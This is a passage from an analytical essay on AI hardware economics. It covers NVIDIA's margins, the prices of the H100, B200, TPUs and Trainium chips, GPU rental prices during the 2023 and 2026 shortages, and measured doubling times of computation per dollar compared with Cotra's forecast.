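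Combining the two methods would be a mistake. Applying NVIDIA's 64% company-wide margin to the H100's estimated production cost gives a price of $9,200, less than a third of the real one. The A100 didn't sell at a 64% margin over its component costs either. NVIDIA's accounts include costs that estimates for a single chip leave out, and Epoch AI notes that most Blackwell revenue comes from larger systems, which probably have lower margins than the chip.

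The margin also pays for research and software that make the chips faster or more useful, so arguably not all of it should be treated as excess profit. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA spent more than $10 billion developing its modern GPU designs. Spread over the 3 million Blackwell GPUs NVIDIA had shipped by October 2025, that would add about $3,300 to the cost of each, or about half the production cost. The amount per GPU falls as NVIDIA sells more.

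NVIDIA's accounts show that these costs explain little of the increase. Of every $100 in sales in the year to January 2021, NVIDIA spent about $38 on production and $35 on operating expenses, which include research and software, and kept $27 as operating profit. In the quarter to October 2025, it spent $27 on production and only $10 on operating expenses, and kept $63. Its operating expenses in those three months were about as high as in the whole earlier year, but its sales had grown much faster. NVIDIA could have charged roughly half as much for the same products and still made its old profit margin of 27%.

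Higher production costs explain little of the price difference between the A100 and the H100, but more of the difference between the H100 and the B200. The H100 cost about $1,500 more to make than the A100 and sold for $18,000 more. The B200 costs about $3,100 more to make than the H100 and sold for about $5,000 more than the H100 did in 2023.

Memory is the main reason. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 55% of component spending by the four largest American AI chip designers in 2024 to 60% in 2025. By October 2026, NVIDIA had committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and it attributed the increase mainly to long-term memory contracts. Higher memory prices may also partly explain its lower margin forecast. When NVIDIA passes such costs on at a 75% margin, the price rises by four times the added cost, so the GB300's extra memory,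 which costs about $1,500, adds $6,000 to the price.

### Servers, networks and power

A chip needs a server, a network and a building, and these roughly double its cost. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that an H100 server cost 38% more than its eight GPUs, which adds about $9,000 per chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the network between servers adds roughly another $10,000 per chip, and land, construction, power supply and cooling add about $5,000. This brings the total for a $24,000 GPU to around $49,000.

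Electricity for a B200 adds 17 cents an hour, or about $6,000 over four years, nearly as much as NVIDIA spent to make the chip.

These costs weaken the effect of NVIDIA's margin on the price of computation. At the company's older margin, a $24,000 H100 would have cost about $16,700. That would have cut the cost of the complete system by 15% and raised its computation per dollar by 18%, compared with 44% for the chip alone. NVIDIA also earns a margin on networking equipment, so the full effect is somewhat larger.

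The extra costs also complicate the price data, because NVIDIA's revenue includes some of them. Epoch AI cites an estimate that complete H100 servers made up only about 20% of NVIDIA's datacentre revenue in 2023. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro built most of the other H100 servers, so their customers paid for parts that NVIDIA's revenue doesn't include.

### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, with a range of $3,400 to $5,000. The v6e has about 93% of an H100's Total Processing Performance, so at $4,100 it delivers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at $26,000.

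Most of that advantage comes from differences in what the two prices include. The H100's price includes NVIDIA's margin, while the v6e's includes only Broadcom's, which Epoch AI puts at around 60%, and nothing for Google's own design work. Broadcom's cost of making a v6e is about $1,750. If production costs are compared instead, the v6e's lead shrinks from nearly six times to between 1.3 and 1.8 times, depending on which estimate for the H100 is right. Some of the remaining lead comes from the v6e having 32 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB, which makes it cheaper to build but less suitable for some large models.

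If Google resold the v6e at a 75% margin over what it pays Broadcom, it would charge $16,400, and the chip would offer about 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar. That ratio is probably a better guide for an outside customer. Until recently, outside customers could only rent TPUs, but Google and Broadcom have begun to sell them directly. Epoch AI notes that comparing supplier prices with customer prices is fair only while Google is the sole direct buyer.

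Amazon's Trainium2 shows a similar pattern. SemiAnalysis estimates that it costs Amazon about $4,000. It is about two-thirds as fast as the H100, so on Epoch AI's measure it offers more than four times the H100's performance per dollar. Amazon owns the company that designs the chip, and Amazon's outside design partners reportedly earn much less from it than Broadcom does from Google.

Estimates for newer TPUs are less certain. For the TPU v7, Epoch AI's median is $12,000, and other analysts' figures range from $8,000 to $13,000. Even so, a forecast based on NVIDIA's prices overstates what Google pays for computation, and Google is one of the few companies that might train the models Cotra had in mind.

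### Cotra's savings from cheaper production and sale

In Cotra's sketch of a 144-fold improvement, three of the factors of 2 were for cheaper production and sale: lower development costs per chip, longer use by buyers, and larger scale with more specialisation.

Development costs have fallen relative to sales because NVIDIA sold far more chips, not because it replaced its designs less often, as Cotra had expected. Operating expenses fell from 35% of revenue to 10%, but NVIDIA kept most of the saving as profit, so buyers saw little of it.

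It is hard to tell whether buyers now use their chips for longer. Epoch AI assumed replacement after two years in its study of training costs, and a lifespan of three to six years in its chip sales data. If each assumption was right for its time, the second factor of 2 has already arrived. But the two were made for different purposes, and a laboratory may stop training on a chip long before its owner retires it. Cotra expected longer use because she thought progress would slow, and it has not slowed yet.

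Larger scale has had mixed effects so far. NVIDIA's revenue from AI computing hardware and related services grew from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $111 billion in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year. As revenue grew, packaging and then memory ran short. By the last quarter of 2025, the four large American designers were using about 97% of the world's HBM. Speed per dollar of production cost barely changed from the H100 to the B200. Specialisation has worked better, at least for Google, whose v6e delivers up to 1.8 times the H100's performance per dollar of production cost.

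NVIDIA's customers have therefore received little of the eightfold gain from these three factors, although Cotra allowed 20 years for it. Competition could deliver part of it quickly. If NVIDIA sold the B200 at the 60% margin that Broadcom earns on TPUs, the chip would cost $16,000 instead of $35,000, which would improve its price-performance 2.2-fold.

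## The 2023 shortage and the price of renting chips

Cotra based her price of computation on the cost of renting a V100, so the rents of later chips are the closest check on her forecast. But rents depend on supply and demand as well as chip quality. In 2023, buyers wanted far more H100s than NVIDIA could deliver. By late 2025, an H100 rented for little more than half its 2023 price, and rents rose again in 2026.

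### How the shortage arose

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, just as the first H100 systems were reaching customers, and other companies rushed to build similar products. Epoch AI estimates that spending on H100s rose from $1.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $13.4 billion in the fourth, in 2025 dollars. Supply therefore grew about sevenfold during the year, but demand grew faster.

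High-bandwidth memory was one of two components that held production back. South Korea's SK Hynix was the only firm shipping the newest type in volume in mid-2023 and had over 95% of the market, according to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 563 Is CoWoS Capacity Causing a GPU Shortage* (2023). Samsung expected to start shipping later that year. Micron was further behind because it had backed a rival design until 2018.

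The other was TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). The H100 needs it because the memory has to sit in the same package to deliver enough bandwidth, according to HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up*. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed packaging for the delays: "It is not the shortage of AI chips" (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC*). He said TSMC was trying to meet about 80% of its customers' needs and would take 18 months to catch up, which meant early 2025.

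According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Liu said demand for CoWoS had tripled in a year. TechPowerUp (2023) reported that the research firm TrendForce put the increase at almost 50% since the start of 2023 and expected packaging capacity to grow by 30% to 40% in 2024. Even by TrendForce's lower estimate, demand had grown more in a few months than capacity was expected to grow in all of 2024.

### Posted prices at the large clouds

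Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began renting out the A100 in November 2020, at $32.77 an hour for a machine with eight, according to TechRadar's *AWS unveils new Nvidia-powered GPU cloud instances*. That is $4.10 an hour per chip "on demand", meaning the customer can stop at any time. *AWS launches its next-gen GPU instances* (2020) gives just under $20 an hour for the same machine with a one-year commitment and $11.57 with a three-year one, or about $2.50 and $1.45 per chip. Customers who signed for three years at launch kept the $1.45 rate through most of 2023.

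In June 2025, AWS cut its on-demand prices by 33% for the A100 and 44% for the H100. In *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025), AWS attributed the cuts to savings from its growing scale and said that demand for GPUs had outpaced supply across the industry. A year later, an H100 cost $6.88 an hour at AWS, $11.06 at Google and $12.29 at Microsoft's Azure, based on the machine prices collected in *Spotlight* (2026). The 44% cut implies that AWS had also charged about $12.29 before June 2025.

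These prices are for machines with eight linked H100s, the kind that large training runs need. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists an Azure rate of only $6.98, apparently for a machine with a single H100.

AWS also sells "capacity blocks", which reserve chips for a set period at prices that AWS adjusts according to supply and demand. In January 2026, it raised the rate for eight H200s from $36.18 to $41.61 an hour in most regions, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. It added about 20% in July and about 15% in October, so an H200 reservation cost almost 60% more than at the start of the year.

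TradingPedia's *AWS Raises GPU Capacity Block Prices 20% for AI Workloads* (2026) lists the July rates per chip as $2.21 for an A100, $5.19 for an H100 in the United States and $12.36 for a B200. The H100 rate rose to $5.97 in October. According to the German market report *Amazon-Aktie* (2026), AWS did not raise the A100's price earlier in the year but raised it in October, when the chip was more than six years old.

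### Specialist providers and long contracts

Most GPU rentals by value are made under contracts with unpublished prices. The best public record of these prices is SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which comes with a price history for the H100. The contract column below shows the middle half of the prices in a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, many of them specialist providers, whose main business is renting out GPUs. The composite index combines several kinds of rental and gives the large cloud providers the most weight.

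| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | | |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | | $6.62 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | | $5.78 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $3.90 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.50–3.00 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
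| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | Sold out | |

The midpoint of the contract range fell by 44%, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.40 by April 2026. Contract prices were already falling in the second half of 2023, while TSMC was still turning orders away.

The composite index did not capture the upturn in prices in early 2026. It hardly moved between October and March, while the price of one-year contracts rose by almost 40%. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), providers of on-demand chips usually keep their posted price fixed for long periods and let the number of idle chips vary, so posted prices often change only after contract prices have. A posted price is also of little use when no chips are available at that price.

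Specialist providers undercut the large clouds throughout. Lambda charged $2.49 an hour for an H100 in early 2025, according to *TURBO* (2025). *AquiLLM* (2026) found H100s listed at $2 to $3.50 on specialists' pricing pages in September 2026, and at $7 to $11 on those of large clouds. Some specialists charged more, including Nebius, which raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October and its B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reported.

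Customers often pay less than the advertised rate. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised H100 price was $3.53 an hour, but an index of actual transactions at specialist providers was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The latest figures, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), are "implied" prices of $2.95 for the H100 and $9.52 for the B200 on 28 November.

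The B200's rental price is harder to trace because the sources disagree. SemiAnalysis' composite index for it was $3.68 in April 2026. The Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites data from the price tracker Silicon Data that show it rising by around 15%, from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. Another tracker, Ornn, recorded rises of 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100 between January and the autumn, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Both trackers show B200 rents rising, but a forecaster's estimate of the rate would depend heavily on which one they used. The financial data company S&P Global Energy began publishing daily GPU rental prices in late 2026, partly because differences in service and contract terms make prices hard to compare.

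### Why rents rose in 2026

Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected Blackwell chips to push the H100's rent down further because they offered cheaper computation. SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal mainly to demand for inference, first for openly available models and then for AI agents that call a model many times during long tasks. Image and video generation added to the demand. SemiAnalysis found that by March customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and some companies were renewing H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier.

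Rising memory prices reduced supply at the same time. Contract prices for two types of ordinary computer memory were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the memory added to their costs, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected return no longer justified the expense.

SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has some interest in an active market, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* also attributes rising H100 rents in China to inference. One popular AI application there had made free users wait a week after reaching their usage limit. In Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*, an executive at the cloud provider Neysa said that customers in India renewing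 one-year H100 contracts faced price increases of 50% to 70%.

The increase was much weaker for older and smaller chips. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median posted price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The group containing the A100 and H100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Monthly changes in the mix of listings probably exaggerate the rise for the newest group, since the expensive B200 and B300 joined it during this period.

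### FLOP per dollar from rental

The next table uses the rental formula to convert rents into computation per dollar, in units of 1e17 FLOP per dollar and without adjustment for inflation. It assumes dense 16-bit speed and a fixed utilisation of one-third, Cotra's original assumption. Under these assumptions, an A100 performs 3.7e17 operations an hour, an H100 1.19e18 and a B200 2.7e18. Using 40% utilisation instead would raise every figure by a fifth.

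| Year | A100, AWS on demand | H100, AWS on demand | H100, other on demand | H100, one-year contract | B200, other on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 0.9 | | | | |
| 2023 | 0.9 | 1.0 | | 3.9 | |
| 2024 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 5.0 | |
| 2025 | 1.4 (from June) | 1.7 (from June) | 4.4 | 6.4 | |
| January 2026 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Latest in 2026 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.0 (November) | 5.0 (April) | 2.8 (November) |

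The AWS columns assume that AWS changed its on-demand prices only in June 2025. The H100 columns for other on-demand rentals and one-year contracts use averages of SemiAnalysis' midpoints up to January 2026. The November figures use EconoTimes' implied prices, so changes during 2026 are less reliable in the on-demand columns than in the contract column.

Computation per dollar depends more on which rental price is used than on the year. In 2024, one dollar bought five times as much computation on a one-year H100 contract as on demand at AWS. At the 2020 rate for a three-year commitment, an A100 delivered 2.6e17 FLOP per dollar, more than an H100 (2.3e17) or B200 (2.2e17) reserved through AWS's short capacity blocks in July 2026.

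At AWS's on-demand prices, a B200 delivers 1.9e17 FLOP per dollar, only 10% more than an H100, because its higher price offsets most of its extra speed. The calculation uses a B200 price of $14.24 an hour. TradingPedia gives that figure for a machine with eight B200s, but it must be the price per GPU, since AWS charges $12.36 per GPU even for a reservation.

On the November prices, the B200 is worse value than the H100 for 16-bit training, because it costs 3.2 times as much per hour and is only 2.3 times as fast. With the 1.6-fold speed-up that 4-bit training typically brings, it would reach 4.5e17 FLOP per dollar, slightly better value than an H100 running in 16 bits. Its renters are probably also paying for memory and fast inference. The gap between B200 and H200 rents shrank to 28 cents in November 2025, when supply was plentiful, and widened to $1.80 by the following spring, according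 to Tunguz (2026). In November 2026 it was $2.64.

### When the H100 became better value than the A100

The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so at equal utilisation it is better value whenever it rents for less than 3.2 times as much. At AWS's on-demand prices, it cost 3.0 times as much before June 2025 and 2.5 times as much afterwards. The H100 therefore provided about 6% more computation per dollar from the start and 26% more after the price cuts.

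A 6% lead is too small to show which chip was better value, because utilisation varies by much more than that. Meta's H100s trained only 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast as ByteDance's well-tuned A100s. A developer who got the same speedup would have done better to keep renting A100s from AWS until at least June 2025, when the two chips became roughly equal value.

The A100 remained better value for longer on work that depends on memory bandwidth. In March 2025, Azure charged about three times as much for eight H100s as for eight A100s. *Terabyte-Scale Analytics in the Blink of an Eye* (2025) found that the A100 machine completed 1.72 times as many database queries per dollar as the H100 machine.

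Under long contracts, the H100 probably offered more performance per dollar than the A100 as soon as developers could get one. In early 2023 an H100 rented for $3.05 an hour. To match its performance per dollar, an A100 would have had to rent for 96 cents an hour, but AWS had charged $1.45 for a three-year commitment in 2020. By October 2025 the matching rent had fallen to 54 cents. This comparison leaves out the months a developer might have waited for H100s, during which an available A100 would have been more useful.

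### Why rents and purchase prices diverge

Epoch AI's representative purchase price for an H100 fell by 13% between 2023 and 2025, while one-year rents fell by more than 40%. Purchase prices and rents can even move in opposite directions, because rents depend on the supply available now, while buyers also consider the chip's use in future years.

An owner has to recover the cost of the chip from the hours it is rented out:

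break-even rent = total cost ÷ (years of use × 8,760 × share of hours rented)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. An H100 with its server, network and building costs about $49,000. Before electricity, staff and interest, the owner needs the following hourly rent:

| | 60% of hours rented | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years of use | $2.33 | $1.75 | $1.40 |
| Six years of use | $1.55 | $1.17 | $0.93 |

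If a chip is rented out 80% of the time for four years, a 13% cut in the price of the GPU alone would lower the break-even rent from $1.75 to about $1.63. Expectations about the chip's working life and idle time affect the break-even rent far more. If buyers expect a better chip to make theirs obsolete soon, they need a higher rent to justify the purchase, even though customers will be willing to pay less.

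Once an owner has bought a chip, the rent can fall below the level needed to recover the purchase price, because an owner with idle chips gains from any rent above the running costs. This is how rents could fall so far in 2024 and 2025. In a shortage, the owner can charge whatever the most eager customer will pay, even if NVIDIA's price doesn't change. Over the longer run, rents and chip prices move together, since high rents encourage cloud companies to order more chips, and expensive servers discourage them from adding supply.

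The 2026 rise in rental prices also changed the argument over how long chips keep their value. Financial analysts had criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of chips over six years, and some preferred about three. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using Ornn's data, found that every GPU model it tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than a steady six-year decline in value would imply. Those prices come from a shortage, though, and could fall quickly if supply caught up.

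### A passing shortage or a lasting rise

The 2023 shortage was mostly temporary. Liu expected TSMC to need until early 2025 to catch up with demand, and by the last quarter of 2024 the one-year contract price had fallen by a third from its 2023 level. The price kept falling after that, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent rise in the price of computation.

The argument for a lasting price rise depends on the second shortage, which has different causes from the first. TSMC's most advanced manufacturing lines and several kinds of memory are in short supply at the same time, and inference creates demand that continues after a model is trained. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects capacity to remain short through 2027 and described the demand already in place for 2028 as remarkable. Novaknown's *Nvidia Told Major Customers AI Systems Will Cost 15% More* (2026) relays a Bloomberg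 report, based on unnamed sources, that some large customers will pay over 15% more for NVIDIA systems from early 2027. It is unclear how much of that increase is for the GPUs.

High prices also give memory makers and TSMC a strong reason to expand, as they did after 2023, so two shortages in four years look more like a cycle than a permanent change. But each phase can last for years. In about 2024, Neysa's customers mostly wanted contracts of six to 12 months. Many now sign for at least three years to protect against further price increases. If rents fall before those contracts end, these customers will still be paying the higher price.

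A forecast with a steady doubling time does not account for such swings in rental prices, which were large compared with the progress it predicts. Between early 2023 and October 2025, the computation a dollar bought on a one-year H100 contract rose 1.8-fold, although the chip had not changed. That is about two years of progress at the rate Cotra forecast. Rents then rose over the next six months, reversing about 15 months of that progress.

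## Measured rates of improvement against the assumed doubling times

Rental prices swung too widely between 2023 and 2026 to show how fast the hardware was improving. Purchase prices moved less, so most studies of the trend divide a chip's peak speed by its purchase price. These studies find that price-performance doubles every 1.7 to 2.8 years, while direct comparisons of the A100 with its successors give doubling times of 1.8 to 8 years. The estimates differ mainly because they use different start dates, number formats and prices.

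### FP32 speed per dollar

In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for 33 chips that researchers commonly used for machine learning, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. For GPUs in general, it doubled every 2.5 years. This general figure adds little evidence beyond the 2.46 years from Epoch AI's 2022 study, because the two studies drew partly on the same catalogue of GPUs.

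Epoch AI took each chip's launch price, adjusted it for inflation and spread it over two years of use, as Cotra had done. For chips with no purchase price, such as Google's TPUs, it used Google Cloud's rental rates on 3 July 2023 and assumed that 40% of the rate was profit.

FP32 performance is a poor guide to which chip is best for AI. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, was the best value in the study by this measure, at 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar. In 4-bit integer arithmetic, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 delivers about ten times as many operations per dollar as the Radeon. Machine learning chips also looked like worse value than ordinary GPUs. Epoch AI suspects this is partly because FP32 performance doesn't measure their fastest circuits, and partly because their buyers also pay for memory and fast links between chips.

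Our World in Data's long-run series has the same limitation. It uses Epoch AI's dataset of more than 180 AI chips, for which Epoch AI took launch prices from news coverage and price archives when datasheets had none. Our World in Data leaves out TPUs and converts the prices to 2024 dollars. The series's October 2025 version covered GPUs used for notable AI models and GPUs designed for machine learning. By March 2026, Our World in Data had narrowed the first group to GPUs used for major models with over a billion parameters.

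*A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* (Ponce, 2026) replotted the series, which then held 51 GPUs released between June 2008 and December 2023. The best price-performance on sale rose from about 500 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2008 to over 50 billion in late 2022, a hundredfold gain in 14.5 years, or a doubling every 2.2 years. Ponce describes a sharp acceleration in the AI era, but the card with the highest final value is the same Radeon gaming card, which few laboratories would choose for a large training run.

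The data also stop a year before Blackwell shipped, and adding Blackwell would make the improvement look slower. At the prices given earlier, the A100 delivers 1.6 billion FP32 operations per second per dollar, the H100 2.2 billion and the B200 2.1 billion. However, the B200 offers almost twice the H100's 16-bit speed per dollar.

A doubling time of 2.5 years is still widely cited. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives it as the current rate for GPUs, but its source is Epoch AI's 2022 study, whose data end in 2021 and include no chip newer than the A100's generation.

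### The MIT study

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* covers the chips that laboratories buy. The researchers found launch prices for 68 of their 102 GPUs and fitted a steady growth rate to performance per dollar between 2007 and 2025. They used nominal prices, so the last column below shows their results adjusted for consumer price inflation of about 2.5% a year.

| Quantity per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time, nominal | Doubling time, constant dollars |
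|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, dense | 41% | 2.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 16-bit speed, sparse | 50% | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 32-bit speed, dense | 31% | 2.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 32-bit speed, sparse | 40% | 2.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Memory size | 9% | 8.0 years | 6.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 8% | 9.2 years | 7.0 years |

The fastest chip of each year improved more slowly per dollar than the range as a whole. Its 16-bit speed grew by 69% a year, but its price grew by 23%, so its 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 38% a year and doubled every 2.2 years. Its 32-bit speed per dollar doubled about every 2.8 years.

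In 32-bit arithmetic, speed grew much faster in the MIT data than in Epoch AI's dataset of 170 devices. Speed per dollar grew at almost the same rate in both, 31% a year compared with 30%, because the prices of NVIDIA's datacentre chips rose enough to cancel the difference. In 16-bit arithmetic, speed per dollar grew 41% a year in the MIT data and 30% in Epoch AI's.

The paper also discusses work by Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of a given FP32 speed fell by about 24% a year across all classes of GPU, a doubling time of 2.5 years. These 32-bit results agree partly by luck, because the MIT figure includes tensor cores and the Baily figure does not.

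Launch prices are the weakest part of the MIT data. The study's highest value, 50 TFLOP/s of 16-bit speed per $1,000, apparently belongs to a Blackwell chip priced at $45,000. At $35,000, the middle of Huang's range, the value would be 64. An error of that size hardly changes an 18-year trend but greatly affects a five-year one.

The 16-bit trend includes one-time gains from 16-bit hardware and tensor cores. Forecasters in 2020 already had those gains in their starting figures, so the trend probably overstates the rate they were trying to predict.

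### Epoch AI's average for chips sold since 2023

In 2026, Epoch AI measured what the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter:

performance per dollar = total (TPP × units sold) ÷ total (price × units sold)

Total processing performance (TPP) weights each operation by its number of bits. The data cover 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, in constant late-2025 dollars. They begin in 2023 because earlier sales figures are sparse.

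Performance per dollar rose from 5.6e11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4e12 in the last quarter of 2025. A fitted exponential grows by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). In nominal dollars, it grows by 45% a year, doubling every 1.9 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, still gives 49%, so the rate does not yet reflect the higher memory and system prices of 2026.

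GPU price-performance grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. The averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly spending data, with the value for an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0.92 | None |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 0.87 | None |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0.98 | None |
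| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold gain in 2.75 years, a doubling time of 2.1 years rather than the fitted line's 1.7. The fitted line is steeper because the average fell during 2023, as H100s displaced other chips that were better value on paper. Twelve quarters with one big change of hardware are weak evidence for a steady rate. The 90% interval reflects the scatter around the fitted line but doesn't account for the possibility of another flat stretch like the one before mid-2024.

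### From the A100 to Blackwell

On the same index, the A100 stood at 0.63 and the H100 at 0.80 in early 2023. The GB200 stood at 1.73 in early 2025 and the GB300 at 2.33 in late 2025. These values imply prices of about $12,000 for the A100, $37,300 for the GB200 and $42,300 for the GB300.

The index can't simply be read backwards to 2020. Epoch AI adjusts the A100's price for inflation from 2023, the start of its series, but the chip had been on sale since May 2020. Measuring from the launch means treating $12,000 as the 2020 price and inflating it from there, by about 16% to early 2023 and 24% to 2025. The doubling time is then:

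doubling time = years elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln (gain)

In 16-bit arithmetic, the A100 provides 26 TFLOP/s per $1,000 and the GB200 provides 67, a 2.6-fold gain in 4.75 years. The doubling time is therefore 3.5 years in nominal dollars. In 2025 dollars, the A100's price is $14,900 instead of $12,000, so it provides only 21 TFLOP/s per $1,000. The gain is then 3.2-fold and the doubling time is 2.8 years.

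The table shows the same calculation for each chip, from May 2020 to the middle of the relevant quarter. Each cell gives the doubling time in nominal dollars, then in constant dollars.

| From the A100 to | Epoch AI's index | 16-bit speed | FP8 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, early 2023 | 8.0 / 4.9 years | 8.0 / 4.9 years | 2.0 / 1.8 years |
| GB200, early 2025 | 3.5 / 2.8 years | 3.5 / 2.8 years | 2.0 / 1.8 years |
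| GB300, late 2025 | 3.1 / 2.6 years | 4.6 / 3.7 years | 2.5 / 2.2 years |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 at its 2023 price offered only 27% more speed per dollar than the A100 had almost three years earlier. Using FP8 doubles the H100's speed per dollar, but the A100 has no FP8 mode, so the comparison still uses its 16-bit speed.

The GB300 beats the GB200 only on Epoch AI's index, which counts its higher FP4 speed.

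All these results depend on uncertain prices. Epoch AI's price range for the GB200 is $33,000 to $42,000, which puts the 16-bit doubling time in constant dollars between 2.6 and 3.2 years. If large customers paid more than $12,000 for an A100 in 2020, progress was faster than the table shows. At $15,000, the GB200's doubling time would fall from 2.8 years to 2.4.

A comparison over a longer period gives a faster rate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, a doubling roughly every 1.8 years. If the GB300's 16-bit score is used instead, the gain is about 25 times, a doubling every 2.0 years. Tensor cores account for much of the gain in both cases, and they arrived before Cotra's forecast began.

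### Why the measures disagree

The start date affects the measured doubling time most. An A100 bought in early 2023 and a GB200 bought in early 2025 differ by a factor of 2.7 on Epoch AI's index, which is a doubling every 1.4 years. Measured from the A100's launch, the doubling time between the same two chips is 2.8 years. Epoch AI uses one price for the A100 throughout, so starting in 2023 leaves out almost three years in which the chip got no cheaper in nominal terms.

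Starting in early 2023 also leaves out most of the disappointing step from the A100 to the H100. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the highest NVIDIA score on the index rose from 0.80 for the H100 to 1.73 for the GB200, a rate of doubling every 1.8 years. The starting price was high because the H100 was in short supply, so part of the later gain was a return to more normal value. The H100's own score rose from 0.80 to 1.00 by late 2025 only because its price fell and other prices rose.

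Weighting by sales changes when progress appears in the average. When a new chip goes on sale, most spending still goes to the old one, so the average hardly moves at first, then climbs quickly as buyers switch. Between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, the average rose by 80%, while the GB200's score rose by 2%. Most of the rise in the average came from buyers moving to the GB300, which went on sale in 2025. These delays should even out over several generations, but Epoch AI's series covers little more than one.

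Custom chips, which Epoch AI prices at what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers, mainly affect the level of average price-performance, not its growth rate. Repeating the fit with only the NVIDIA lines that Epoch AI lists separately (A100, H100 and H200, H20, GB200 and GB300) still gives growth of 48% a year, a doubling every 1.8 years. All the other chips together raise the average by 22% in the first quarter of 2023 and by 9% in the last quarter of 2025.

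The number format has a larger effect. Using the GB300's 16-bit score instead of its FP4 score lowers growth in Epoch AI's full dataset from 49% to about 40% a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 years to 2.0. The GB300 made up more than half of all spending in the last quarter, so its 4-bit mode accounts for much of the difference between this trend and the slower ones.

Inflation affects comparisons that start in 2020 much more than those that start in 2023, because about two-thirds of the rise in consumer prices had happened by 2023. Adjusting for it shortens the GB200's doubling time from 3.5 years to 2.8, but Epoch AI's figure only from 1.9 to 1.7. The MIT study's results are in nominal dollars, so they look slightly slow compared with trends in constant dollars.

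Measured price-performance improves faster when based on the price of a complete system rather than a chip. NVIDIA listed the DGX A100 at $25,000 per GPU, and a GB200's share of its rack costs about $42,000. At these prices, 16-bit speed per constant dollar doubles every 1.9 years, compared with every 2.8 years at chip prices. The doubling time is shorter because the server roughly doubled the cost of an A100, whereas the rest of the rack adds only about 13% to the cost of a GB200. If the DGX sold for 25% below its list price, the doubling time would be 2.2 years.

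### The measure closest to the forecasts

Cotra was forecasting the cost of large training runs, so the ideal test would use datacentre chips, measure tensor-core speed, include the cost of the server, adjust for inflation and count shorter number formats only for the speed they add in practice. None of the published trends does all of this. FP32 trends exclude the tensor cores that do the training, and Epoch AI's 2026 trend starts too late and is based on peak FP4 speed.

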